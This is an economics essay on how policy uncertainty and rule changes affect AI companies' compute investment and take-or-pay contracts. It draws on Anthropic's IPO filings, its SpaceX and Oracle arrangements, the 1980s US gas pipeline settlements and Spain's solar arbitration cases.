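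The tariffs of 2025 were a much larger shock. By mid-year, the average American tariff had reached a level last seen in the 1940s. In *Trade Policy Sentiment and Corporate Investment*, Caldara, Ferrante and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score companies' comments on tariffs in about 21,500 earnings calls, from −1 for a serious threat to +1 for a major opportunity. Human readers scored a sample of the same passages and agreed with the model about three-quarters of the time on whether the tone was positive or negative.

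They then compared 830 firms that were unhappy about tariffs with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other firms whose investment had grown at the same pace from 2021 to 2024. In 2025 the unhappy firms' investment growth was on average about 7.5 percentage points lower than the control's, though the range of plausible estimates is wide. They acknowledge that they can't rule out another explanation, which is that poor prospects may lead a firm both to complain about tariffs and to invest less.

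The AI boom also complicates the comparison, because firms in the comparison group did much of the AI spending. If AI led those firms to invest more, the firms unhappy about tariffs would seem to have fallen behind even if tariffs had no effect. The paper reports that optimism about AI and unhappiness about tariffs were almost unrelated across more than 22,000 calls. But that check counts each call equally, while the synthetic control adds up dollars, and a few companies account for a huge share of AI spending. The paper's simpler regression is less exposed to this problem because it gives every firm the same weight. It implies a difference of about 4 points, which barely changes after controlling for optimism about AI.

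This study measures firms' dislike of tariffs, which reflects higher costs as well as uncertainty. The transcripts suggest that uncertainty both delayed and hastened investment. About 10 percent of the unhappy firms discussed postponing investment, and about 8 percent discussed bringing it forward to get ahead of the tariffs. Of the unhappy firms that mentioned plans to change investment because of tariffs, about two-thirds planned to invest more, perhaps to move their supply chains.

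### Why did AI spending keep growing?

Spending on AI seems to contradict these findings. The four largest spenders plan to spend at least $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024. Over much of the same period, companies had good reason to be unsure what governments would do. The share of listed American firms with a negative view of tariffs rose from about 5 percent at the start of 2024 to nearly 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, according to Caldara and colleagues' 2026 paper, and was still around 40 percent in the second half of the year. The tariff figures cover only one policy and stop in December 2025, but the rules for AI companies kept changing in 2026, as with the short-lived restrictions on Anthropic's models in June.

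The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because the effects in these studies are small compared with the growth in AI spending. Spending can grow very quickly and still be lower than it would have been under steadier rules. Suppose that policy uncertainty doubled and that Gulen and Ion's 8.7 percent drop applied in full to the four companies. Without the extra uncertainty, they would have spent about $789 billion in 2026 instead of $720 billion. The missing $69 billion would be hard to notice in a total that had nearly tripled.

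The 8.7 percent may not apply to such large companies. *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Firm-Level Investment* found no apparent effect on the largest fifth or so of listed firms. But in Caldara and colleagues' results for 2025, the link between unhappiness about tariffs and lower investment was about twice as strong among the 100 companies that spent the most. The two findings may be compatible, because a very large company can probably cope with general doubt about taxes and budgets more easily than with a tariff on equipment it has to import.

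High expected returns alone could explain the boom if most projects would be profitable under any likely rules. Companies' willingness to spend more than their operating cash flow suggests that they expect high returns, but it doesn't show that those expectations are realistic. The explanation is also weaker for marginal projects, which a bad rule change could make unprofitable.

Projects probably also go ahead despite policy uncertainty because delay is expensive, in lost rent and ageing chips. If customers stopped competing for computing capacity, though, the uncertainty could start to hold projects back.

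Policy changes may also have mostly favored the builders. In April 2025, the US government exempted computers and many chips from its new tariffs nine days after announcing the tariffs. In July 2026, it made exporting chips to the United Arab Emirates easier. An index that counts articles would treat such changes much like unfavorable ones, but a company that expects exemptions has less to fear from instability. This can't fully explain why spending kept growing, because it did so despite the restrictions on Anthropic's models, which were an unfavorable change.

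Quarterly totals can't separate these explanations, because demand for AI was rising at the same time. Researchers would need records of when each company bought land, applied for power, ordered chips or cancelled for each project. They could then compare a company's sites exposed to a rule change with its other sites in the same quarter, since growing demand for the company's services would affect both groups.

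| Explanation | What the project records should show |
|---|---|
| Returns were high enough to outweigh the risk | After an unfavourable surprise, companies cancel only their least profitable projects |
| Delay was too expensive | Exposed projects slow down while companies are still looking for land, but not once customers and chips are lined up |
| Changes mostly favoured builders | Spending rises after favourable changes and falls after hostile ones, and the number of changes makes no further difference |
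| Spending would otherwise have been even higher | Exposed sites grow more slowly than the same company's other sites, even if both grow quickly |

More than one of these patterns could appear at once. Researchers could start by comparing the same companies' orders for the Emirates and for neighbouring countries before and after the Emirati decision of July 2026. But the new rule made exports both easier and more predictable, so the comparison would measure the two effects together. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, researchers would need a case closer to China's entry to the WTO, such as a government making a temporary permission permanent without changing its terms.

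## How do take-or-pay compute contracts divide the risk of a rule change?

Project records would show how companies react when a rule changes. Their contracts settle beforehand who pays for the computing capacity that the change leaves idle. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer owes the larger of two sums, the charge for what it uses and the contracted minimum:

payment = p × max(q, mQ)

Here p is the price of a unit of compute, q is the quantity the buyer uses, Q is the quantity it contracted for, and m is the minimum share of Q it must pay for.

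Suppose an AI developer contracts for $1 billion of compute a year and must pay for at least 90 percent of it. A new rule then bars the developer from selling in several countries, and its use falls to 70 percent. It pays $900 million for $700 million of compute, or about 29 percent more per unit used. The provider loses $100 million in revenue and the developer spends $200 million on capacity it doesn't need, so the developer bears two-thirds of the shortfall. If a harsher rule cut use to zero, the provider would still lose only $100 million a year, and the developer would lose $900 million, provided it could pay.

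The division of risk also depends on the period over which the contract measures use. A buyer that reserves particular chips by the month can't use March's missed hours later, but one that commits to spend a certain amount over several years can make up for low use in one quarter by buying more in another, as long as the provider has capacity to sell.

The formula applies to rules that reduce the buyer's use. Other clauses cover rules that stop the provider from delivering or make delivery more expensive.

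### Who pays depends on what the rule prevents

The provider carries most of the policy risk before delivery. Some contracts take effect only once the provider has its permits, power or export licences. Others set delivery deadlines and let the buyer cancel capacity that arrives late. Anthropic can cancel any separately scheduled block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The neocloud Nebius gave Microsoft a similar right in a contract it disclosed in September 2025. If a county's moratorium kept a building from opening, the customer in either deal could cancel and avoid paying for that building's capacity, but it would still be short of compute.

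Buyers don't always use such rights. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast because an outside developer was late with a data centre. Its customer agreed to delay delivery and keep the contract at full value, probably because equivalent capacity would have been hard to find elsewhere.

Force majeure clauses excuse a party from duties that an outside event, such as a flood or a government order, has made impossible. They usually help providers more than buyers, because an order can prevent a provider from building and delivering what it promised. The buyer's main duty is to pay, which contracts commonly exclude from the clause, and an order that takes away the buyer's customers does not stop the buyer from paying. American courts can release a party when a government action destroys the whole purpose of a contract, but they rarely do so merely because a deal has become unprofitable.

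Change-in-law clauses cover rules that make a contract more expensive to perform. They may let the provider pass on a new tariff or tax, require the two sides to renegotiate, or leave the cost with whoever pays it first. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre arrangements run for 20 years and pass fuel costs on to the buyer without a cap, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A rule that made natural gas more expensive could therefore raise Anthropic's bills into the 2040s. Whether a carbon tax would count as a fuel cost depends on the contract wording.

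Export-compliance clauses typically let the provider suspend any service that would break export law. Large sums can depend on whether the buyer must keep paying during the suspension. The buyer has a good argument for not paying if the provider failed to get a licence for its chips, but a poor one if the problem is the buyer's own foreign owners or customers.

A buyer that cannot cancel may still be able to sublet the capacity or assign the contract. If the developer in the example resold its unused $200 million of compute at half price, its loss would fall to $100 million. Providers often insist on approving the new user, since their lenders relied on the original buyer's credit. Subtenants are also harder to find when a rule affects every developer, because all of them are looking at once.

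Outsiders can read few of these clauses. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits Anthropic filed with its prospectus. They include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, with large parts redacted. Rijo lists no cloud-service contracts, so investors have to rely on the prospectus's summary of those.

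### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October ahead of its stock-market listing, discloses commitments to buy at least $475 billion of cloud services. The total is as much as $750 billion with chip leases included, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic owes much of this whether or not it uses the compute.

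"At least" is misleading for the first figure. It includes $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which adds up only if SpaceX is counted at $120.5 billion, the most Anthropic could spend under contracts that either side can cancel. Without SpaceX, the first figure falls to about $354 billion. Most of the other $85 billion appears to belong to the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, for which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also gives a maximum, $86 billion.

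Anthropic raised its totals in two later amendments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the second, on 10 November, put all purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for compute and supporting infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

The largest cloud contracts differ mainly in how Anthropic can leave them. Sean supplied the amounts and dates for Google, Amazon and Microsoft from the first November amendment. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) provides the exit terms and the SpaceX figures.

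| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above, and for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
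| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet earned. Even if all of it arrived within a year, it would cover only about 15 percent of the $70.7 billion due. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices for multi-year minimums, which would shift some of the risk to them.

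A rule that cut Anthropic's sales would therefore leave most of its costs in place. Revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion at a yearly rate. Losing 30 percent of that for a year would cost about $20 billion without lowering any of the cloud minimums. Anthropic could absorb this, since it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Several years of flat revenue would be more dangerous. The payments due by the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, more than 1.5 times current revenue, so a rule that only stopped the company from growing could eventually leave it unable to pay.

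Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. Too little capacity sends customers to competitors, and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay its suppliers. EconoTimes reports that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. This is a sensible precaution against weak demand, but it protects Anthropic from policy changes only if the forecast includes events such as the June order that took two of its models offline.

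Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it, and the terms of that finance affect how it would cope with a shock. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent on its chips, which gives Anthropic more time to pay when money is short. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of postponed rent becomes about $1.19 billion after two years.

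Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more, but it can defer funding tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them, which is when Anthropic would most need the money. Amazon releases its additional $15 billion in stages as it and Anthropic reach milestones for computing capacity, so a delayed permit at an Amazon site could hold up both the compute and some of the funding.

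### The contract either side can leave

SpaceX rents Anthropic compute at its Colossus data centres. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either party could end the deal with 90 days' notice. A passage from SpaceX's filing, reproduced in Willison (2026), confirms these terms. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the final prospectus in June added that neither party could give notice during the first three months. Anthropic had therefore committed to about six months of payments, or less than $7.5 billion of the $45 billion.

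By October the deal was larger and somewhat firmer. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December. The earliest date for giving notice has moved from about August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another. After those dates, Anthropic's firm commitment at any time will be 90 days of payments, around $9.3 billion, or 8 percent of the headline figure.

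The earlier example shows how much such an exit can save. Suppose the developer's $1 billion-a-year contract lasts five years, and a rule permanently cuts its use to 70 percent at the start of the third year. With a 90 percent minimum and no exit, it pays $600 million over the remaining three years for compute it doesn't use. With a fixed fee and the right to leave on 90 days' notice, it pays about $74 million for unused compute and then signs a smaller contract, assuming one is available at the same price.

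But SpaceX can also leave on 90 days' notice. If governments made new data centres harder to build, existing capacity would become more valuable, and SpaceX could end the deal and charge another customer more. A long contract with a fixed price would protect Anthropic from that, so the exit clause is weak evidence that Anthropic was guarding against policy risk. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The company told the US securities regulator that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, and cited the 90-day exit as a reason it did not have to file the contracts publicly.

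Few neoclouds could let customers leave on 90 days' notice, as SpaceX does, because they borrow against their customers' commitments. SpaceX also has a rocket business and a satellite network, though it increasingly depends on Anthropic. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer behind about $5 billion, or 34.5 percent, of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Google, which pays SpaceX $920 million a month, can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). A rule that reduced demand for AI could lead both customers to give notice at about the same time.

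### OpenAI's commitments and Oracle's leases

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The totals differ partly because they measure different things over different periods, and neither is a list of binding minimums. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that suppliers released OpenAI from $800 billion of contracts.

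A clearer renegotiation took place in October 2025, as part of a wider restructuring of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, which left OpenAI freer to choose other suppliers. The following month, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon, and in February 2026 the two companies expanded it by $100 billion over eight years.

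Oracle, which leases data centres and sells computing capacity to OpenAI, can be left with the risk of a rule change because its leases last longer than its OpenAI contract. In December 2025 Oracle disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Its contract with OpenAI, reportedly worth $300 billion, lasts about five years. If export or power rules make the buildings less useful in year seven, OpenAI may already have left, but Oracle will still owe rent for roughly another decade.

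### Does uncertainty shorten contracts?

A buyer that fears a lasting rule change has good reason to prefer a short contract. Suppose the developer in the example faces a 10 percent chance each year that a rule will permanently cut its use to 70 percent. Over a five-year contract, it can expect to waste about $263 million, or $53 million a year. Over ten years, the expected waste rises to $828 million, or $83 million a year, because the rule has more time to take effect and is never lifted. If the developer renewed its contract annually, any loss would last at most a year, and the expected waste over five years would be $82 million.

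This argument depends on the change being permanent. If every year carries a separate 10 percent chance of a bad rule that lasts only for that year, the developer wastes an average of $20 million a year however long the contract is. Rules that change back and forth therefore give buyers less reason to shorten contracts than the threat of a permanent ban does.

Investment in specialised assets, by contrast, encourages longer contracts. A supplier that builds something for one customer is in a weak bargaining position once it has spent the money, much like a foreign investor facing a host government, and a long contract protects it from having to renegotiate. The economist Paul Joskow tested this in 1987 on nearly 300 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. The contracts were longer where the two sides depended more on each other, especially where a utility had built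 its power station next to the mine.

In 1988 Keith Crocker and Scott Masten studied natural gas contracts, whose take-or-pay minimums had by then cost pipelines a lot of money. They found that specialised investment favoured long contracts, but that the parties agreed to shorter ones in the more uncertain years after the 1973 oil embargo. Contracts were also shorter where price regulation had distorted the minimum purchase, since a badly chosen minimum costs more the longer it applies.

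Anthropic's contracts fit the theory of specialised assets fairly well:

| What Anthropic is paying for | Length of commitment | Value to another customer |
|---|---|---|
| Running Nvidia chips at SpaceX | Into 2029, with a 90-day exit from early 2027 | High, according to SpaceX |
| Google-designed chips leased from Broadcom | 5 years | Probably lower, since fewer customers use them |
| Dedicated power and data-centre capacity | 20 years in some cases | Low for an on-site gas plant if no one else wants the site |

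Part of this pattern arises because power plants last much longer than chips. The first two rows are a better test because both concern chips. SpaceX already had the clusters and could use them itself, so it could accept a short commitment. The Broadcom racks were a new purchase for Anthropic, and the lenders who paid for them wanted five years of rent.

Commitments also grew quickly while policy was unsettled. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's fixed and minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, with terms of one to 20 years. Over the same period, its signed leases that had not yet begun grew from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. After 30 June, when the government lifted its restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, the company took on about $245 billion more in minimum obligations. The restrictions had lasted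 18 days and evidently did not deter Anthropic from signing long contracts.

Still, this evidence comes from one company during a compute shortage, and the company might have signed for even longer under steadier rules. A proper test would compare contracts with the same provider for the same kind of chip, signed by customers more and less exposed to a rule change.

A buyer can also allow for uncertainty by accepting a ten-year contract with a lower minimum. In the example, a 70 percent minimum would remove the buyer's loss and leave the provider with the whole $300 million. Anthropic has kept some flexibility over quantity. It expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on additional Google chips between 2028 and 2031, but the amount depends on price, delivery and conditions for deployment, so it leaves the estimate out of its table of commitments.

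Anthropic also secures buildings early and orders most of the chips later, so it can wait for news about tariffs, export rules and better hardware before choosing what to install. But this commits it first to the buildings, which last longest and are hardest to reuse. To benefit most from waiting, it would commit to them last, but it can't because buildings and power take longer to obtain than chips.

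### If a rule stops training

Governments could also restrict what developers do with compute they have already rented. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Either measure could leave committed compute idle, although the wait would probably idle less because a company could keep training with help from its older models.

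Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. If a block on training left a third of that capacity idle, the company would waste about $2.1 billion over 60 days or $3.2 billion over 90.

The actual loss could be much smaller. Anthropic manages its chips as a "single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*) and has told investors that customers want more compute than it has, so it could use many of the idle chips to serve them. This would work less well if the rule stopped every large developer at once, because they would all have spare capacity to sell and prices would fall for both AI services and rented chips.

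The clauses that help a developer most in a temporary pause differ from those that help with a permanent rule. A right to exit on 90 days' notice is almost useless in a pause, because a developer that gives notice on the first day of a 90-day pause pays until the pause ends and then loses the capacity it needs to resume. A spending minimum measured over several years is better, since the developer can make up the spending afterwards. A developer that pauses voluntarily can't argue that a government order prevented it from using the compute.

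A contract could instead suspend the minimum payment during an official pause and add the same number of days at the end. For the $1 billion contract in the example, a 90-day suspension would postpone about $222 million of payments. The provider would still owe interest on its chips during the suspension, and the chips would be 90 days older when payments resumed, so the provider would want a higher price in return.

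## What happened when governments changed the rules under earlier long-term contracts?

In the 1980s, a rule change left the American gas pipeline industry paying for gas it could not sell, under take-or-pay contracts much like those for compute. AI companies have not yet been through a rule change like that. Spain's solar investors had a promise from the government itself, but the government broke it, and more than a decade later many are still trying to collect compensation.

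### How gas pipelines came to owe billions

Interstate pipelines used to buy gas from producers, carry it and sell it to local utilities. From 1954 federal regulators controlled the price of gas that crossed state lines. By the 1970s the price was so low that producers preferred to sell within their own states, where the controls did not apply, and interstate pipelines ran short. In the cold winter of 1976–77, schools and factories closed for lack of gas.

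Congress responded with the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, which raised the price ceilings on newly found gas and scheduled most of them to end by 1985. Gas from very deep wells lost its ceiling in 1979. Pipelines competed hard for supply. Ceilings still limited the price they could offer for most gas, so they also promised higher minimum purchases. Many contracts ran for 15 to 20 years with minimums of 75 to 90 percent.

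Some pipelines paid more than $9 per thousand cubic feet for deep gas in the early 1980s, when the average price at the well was about $2.50. They could afford to because they mixed it with cheap gas from older contracts and charged customers the average price. Then demand fell because a recession closed factories, households used less gas, and industrial customers switched to oil as it became cheaper. American gas consumption dropped by about 17 percent between 1979 and 1983.

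Pipelines had some protection at first, because many utilities owed them a minimum payment too. In May 1984 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 380, which removed the cost of gas from those minimum payments. Utilities could then buy less from their pipelines without paying for the gas they didn't take, but FERC did not change what the pipelines owed producers.

Suppose a pipeline has contracted for $500 million of gas a year and must pay for at least 80 percent of it, and a utility has promised to buy that minimum from the pipeline at cost. The pipeline owes $400 million and collects the same amount from the utility. After Order 380, the utility cuts its purchases to $150 million, but the pipeline still owes $400 million, leaving it $250 million short. Pipelines could usually take prepaid gas in a later year, but that was little help while demand kept falling.

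FERC approved Order 436 on 9 October 1985 to adapt gas regulation to changed economic conditions, according to *Natural Gas Regulation* (1987), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A pipeline that chose to carry gas for others had to do so for everyone on equal terms, and its customers could gradually convert their rights to buy gas into rights to ship it. Utilities could then buy cheaper gas directly from producers. But the order included only a limited effort to get the old contracts renegotiated, as Resources' *A big change for natural gas* noted at the time. A federal appeals court sent the order back to FERC in June 1987, largely because FERC had exposed the pipelines to competition without dealing with what they owed under those contracts.

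That August the Oil & Gas Journal forecast that the liabilities would reach $11.7 billion by the end of the year. This is about $34 billion in today's money, or roughly half of what Anthropic has to pay its suppliers over 12 months. But the liabilities were for gas that pipelines had not taken, whereas Anthropic expects to use the compute it is paying for.

### Who paid for the unused gas

Under FERC's Order 500, issued in August 1987, a producer that wanted a pipeline to carry its gas to another buyer generally had to subtract that volume from what the pipeline owed it. The order also set out how to share settlement costs. A pipeline that absorbed between 25 and 50 percent of the cost could charge its customers an equal share as a fixed fee and recover any remainder through a surcharge on the gas it carried.

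Most pipelines settled with producers, who commonly accepted about 10 to 20 cents on the dollar. The producers still had the gas and needed cash, and many needed the same pipeline to carry the gas to other buyers. In the example, a settlement at 15 cents would reduce the $250 million shortfall to a $37.5 million payment. If the pipeline absorbed a quarter of that, it would lose $9.4 million and its customers would pay $28.1 million. The producer would give up $212.5 million of payments, though it could sell the gas later.

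FERC wanted the customers whose purchases had fallen most to pay most of the fixed fee, since they had contributed most to the problem. The appeals court held this unlawful, according to a Justice Department brief (1989), because the fee in effect raised the price of past purchases. A pipeline may charge only the rate on file with FERC when it provides the service. FERC had to find other ways to divide the cost.

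When FERC made pipelines fully separate gas sales from transport in 1992, it let them recover all the prudent costs of the change. GAO (1993) reported that the pipelines' preliminary estimate of these costs was $4.8 billion, the largest part of which was for ending or changing gas contracts. The relief came too late for Columbia Gas Transmission, which had filed for bankruptcy in 1991 with contracts to buy gas at well above the market price.

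FERC caused only part of the problem. In *Texas Eastern Transmission Corporation*, a 1992 appeals court opinion, Williams blamed purchase contracts whose prices no longer suited the market. Prices and demand had already begun to fall before Order 380. Someone was going to lose money on gas contracted at $9, and FERC changed who would bear that loss by releasing the utilities but not the pipelines.

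### Spain's broken promise to solar investors

In 2007 Spain's government guaranteed solar producers a fixed price for electricity over the working life of their plants. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law-firm note on how investment treaties might protect data centres, reports that the scheme attracted an estimated €13 billion of foreign investment. Spain installed about half of the world's new solar panels in 2008. But the government had kept household electricity prices too low to cover the payments, and the gap became a growing debt. Between 2010 and 2014 successive governments cut the payments, including those to existing plants, and eventually replaced the fixed prices with a rate of return they set themselves.

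Foreign investors brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets them take a government to arbitration. According to *2025 Arbitration Year In Review* (Gómez, Mateo Pavía and Aránguez, 2026), Spain has faced 52 of these claims and lost 27, though it is still contesting some of those losses. Spanish owners of similar plants lost money under the same cuts but could go only to Spanish courts.

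Quinn Emanuel finds that investors did better when the government had made them an individual commitment, and worse when they had relied on a law that applied to everyone. This is a reasonable guide to drafting a contract, but the cases don't all fit the pattern. Charanne, one of the two wins for Spain that it cites, concerned only the early cuts of 2010. In Eiser (2017), a tribunal ruled against Spain for replacing the whole payment system, even though the investors had relied mainly on general law. A review panel later annulled that award over an arbitrator's undisclosed ties. In Italy, solar producers had individual 20-year contracts with the grid operator, but tribunals still disagreed about whether the government could cut their payments.

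Collecting the money has been harder than winning the cases. Sánchez de la Cruz (2026), a critic of the Spanish government, reports in *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos* that Spain's unpaid bill has reached €2.37 billion, including interest and legal costs. Gómez and colleagues record a single payment, about €32 million in June 2025, on an award to the Japanese company JGC. The European Commission has since opened an investigation into that payment, according to Sánchez de la Cruz (2026) in *Bruselas investiga el único pago que ha hecho España por los laudos*.

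The Commission objects that compensation for a withdrawn subsidy may itself be an illegal subsidy. An EU court accepted this argument in a Romanian case in October 2024, as Lexxion's *Compensation for Non-payment of State Aid Can Constitute State Aid* explains. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended the opposite in the same dispute, but the court does not have to follow the advice.

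Creditors have therefore gone to courts outside the EU. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Spain's claim to immunity in March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *No shield for sovereigns*. Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU por el conflicto* (2026) reported that by October, American judgments had brought the amount creditors could enforce to about €935 million.

A creditor with a judgment still has to find assets to seize, and courts generally protect property that a state uses for official purposes. A Belgian court lifted a €75 million seizure of air-traffic fees in October (Ponce de León, *La justicia belga da la razón a España por el impago*, 2026). Spain's football federation also avoided seizure because an American court found its budget independent of the state's (Economía Digital, *Guerra judicial por las renovables*, 2026).

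Some investors gave up waiting and sold their awards to Blasket, an American fund, which also received the €32 million. On 2 November 2026 the English Court of Appeal ruled that a buyer cannot enforce such an award in England (WilmerHale's *Court of Appeal Rules that ICSID Awards Cannot be Assigned or Enforced* (2026)). If other courts agree, awards will be harder to sell and less useful to lenders as security.

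### Does the comparison hold for compute?

In both countries, the government wanted more supply and encouraged companies to commit money for many years. When the supply arrived and the commitments turned out to be costly, officials protected consumers at the expense of companies that could no longer back out. This is close to the obsolescing bargain, except that the pipeline companies were locked in by contracts with other companies, whereas Spain's investors had put their money into plants they could not move.

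In both cases, too, the rules changed because the market had already turned, so companies lost sales and legal protection at about the same time. A lender that treats a fall in demand for AI and a hostile rule as independent risks, each with a 10 percent chance, will put the chance of both at 1 percent. But if a fall in demand makes the hostile rule 50 percent likely, the chance of both is 5 percent.

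Governments are also making expensive promises to data centres. Virginia's tax exemption cost the state $1.6 billion in its 2025 financial year, according to Quinn Emanuel, and the cost rises as companies build more, as it did with Spain's payments. Illinois announced a two-year suspension of its incentives from July 2026, but it applies to new projects, so it is much milder than what Spain did. Investors who have already built lose nothing unless the state goes back on existing agreements.

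Anthropic's position resembles that of the pipelines after Order 380, although no government put it there. Most of its customers can already leave while it stays bound to its suppliers, so its revenue could fall below what it owes them even without a similar order.

Settlements over compute would probably look different, though, because unused gas stays in the ground and can be sold later. At a 10 percent discount rate, a producer who sells it two years late at the same price loses 17 percent of its value. A chip that sits idle for two years loses a third of its six-year accounting life, and by then customers may prefer a newer model. A compute provider would therefore have more reason to find another user quickly and less reason to accept 15 cents on the dollar and wait. The gas comparison fits buildings and power better than chips, because Anthropic's longest power arrangements and Oracle's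 data-centre leases last about as long as the old gas contracts did.

Compute also has fewer large buyers than gas did. A pipeline could settle with its producers one by one, and when Columbia failed, the other pipelines kept operating. Some of Anthropic's suppliers, such as SpaceX, depend on it so heavily that its failure would do them far more damage. But a handful of companies can renegotiate faster than an industry with thousands of producers, and several of Anthropic's suppliers have invested in it or lent to it. They might postpone its payments rather than force it into bankruptcy.

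No regulator sets the price of compute, which is probably the most important difference from the gas example. Gas customers paid three-quarters of the settlement because FERC let the pipeline charge them and they had few other ways to get gas. An AI developer that added a surcharge for idle chips would lose customers to rivals without one. Unless every developer had the same problem, the loss would stay with the developer, its suppliers and their lenders.

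### What protection can investors buy or negotiate?

| Protection | What triggers it | What it pays | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-in-law compensation | A new law raises the cost of performing a contract | The extra cost, as a higher price or a lump sum | Lost customers; often general taxes |
| Government promise to freeze terms | The government changes a tax or rule that the promise covers | Continued use of the old terms, or money to restore the investor's return | Rules outside the promise; decisions by other governments |
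| Investment treaty | A host government expropriates a foreign investor's property or treats the investor unfairly | Damages, often years later | Domestic investors; most even-handed regulation; many security measures |
| Political risk insurance | An event named in the policy, such as expropriation or a block on moving money abroad | Most of the insured loss, up to a limit | Most ordinary regulation; falling demand |

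Change-in-law compensation works best for measurable costs, such as a tariff on servers. British contracts for privately financed public buildings, for example, have long compensated the builder for laws aimed at the project or its industry, but not for most general changes in law. Such compensation would not have helped the gas pipelines much, because Order 380 reduced their sales but did not change their costs. Some pipelines had a more useful "market-out" clause, which let them cut the price they paid or leave the contract if they could not resell the gas. An equivalent clause for an AI developer would lower its minimum commitment whenever a government order stopped it from selling its models, but the provider's lenders would object.

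Governments offer stabilisation clauses, which are promises to freeze terms, mainly to attract large projects. Older clauses exempt the investor from later laws. Newer ones usually let the government change the law but require it to restore the investor's expected return. Governments can accept the newer kind more easily because they can still regulate everyone in the same way.

Quinn Emanuel advises that a written agreement with a named investor gives a much stronger claim than a general law. The firm represents investors, but the Spanish cases mostly support its advice. A hyperscaler with its own agreement would therefore be safer than a small company relying on India's tax holiday to 2047. A company needs enough bargaining power to get such an agreement, so this can give large companies an advantage when rules are unstable, even if officials don't intend to favour them.

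American companies can sometimes enforce such a promise at home. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by relaxing the buyers' capital rules, and Congress ended that concession in 1989. The Supreme Court ruled in United States v. Winstar (1996) that Congress could change the law but that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. A company with no contract has to argue that the new rule amounts to taking its property, and American courts seldom accept this when the rule only lowers the property's value.

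Investment treaties protect foreign investors, so a US company whose data centre in Virginia loses its permit cannot bring a treaty claim against the United States, the state or the county. A foreign co-owner might be able to, but only under a treaty between its country and the United States. The United States has no investment treaty with India or the United Arab Emirates, so an American company building there would need to invest through a company in a third country that has one to get treaty protection. Quinn Emanuel warns that it should do so before a dispute is foreseeable, and that many treaties exclude companies with no real business in the third country.

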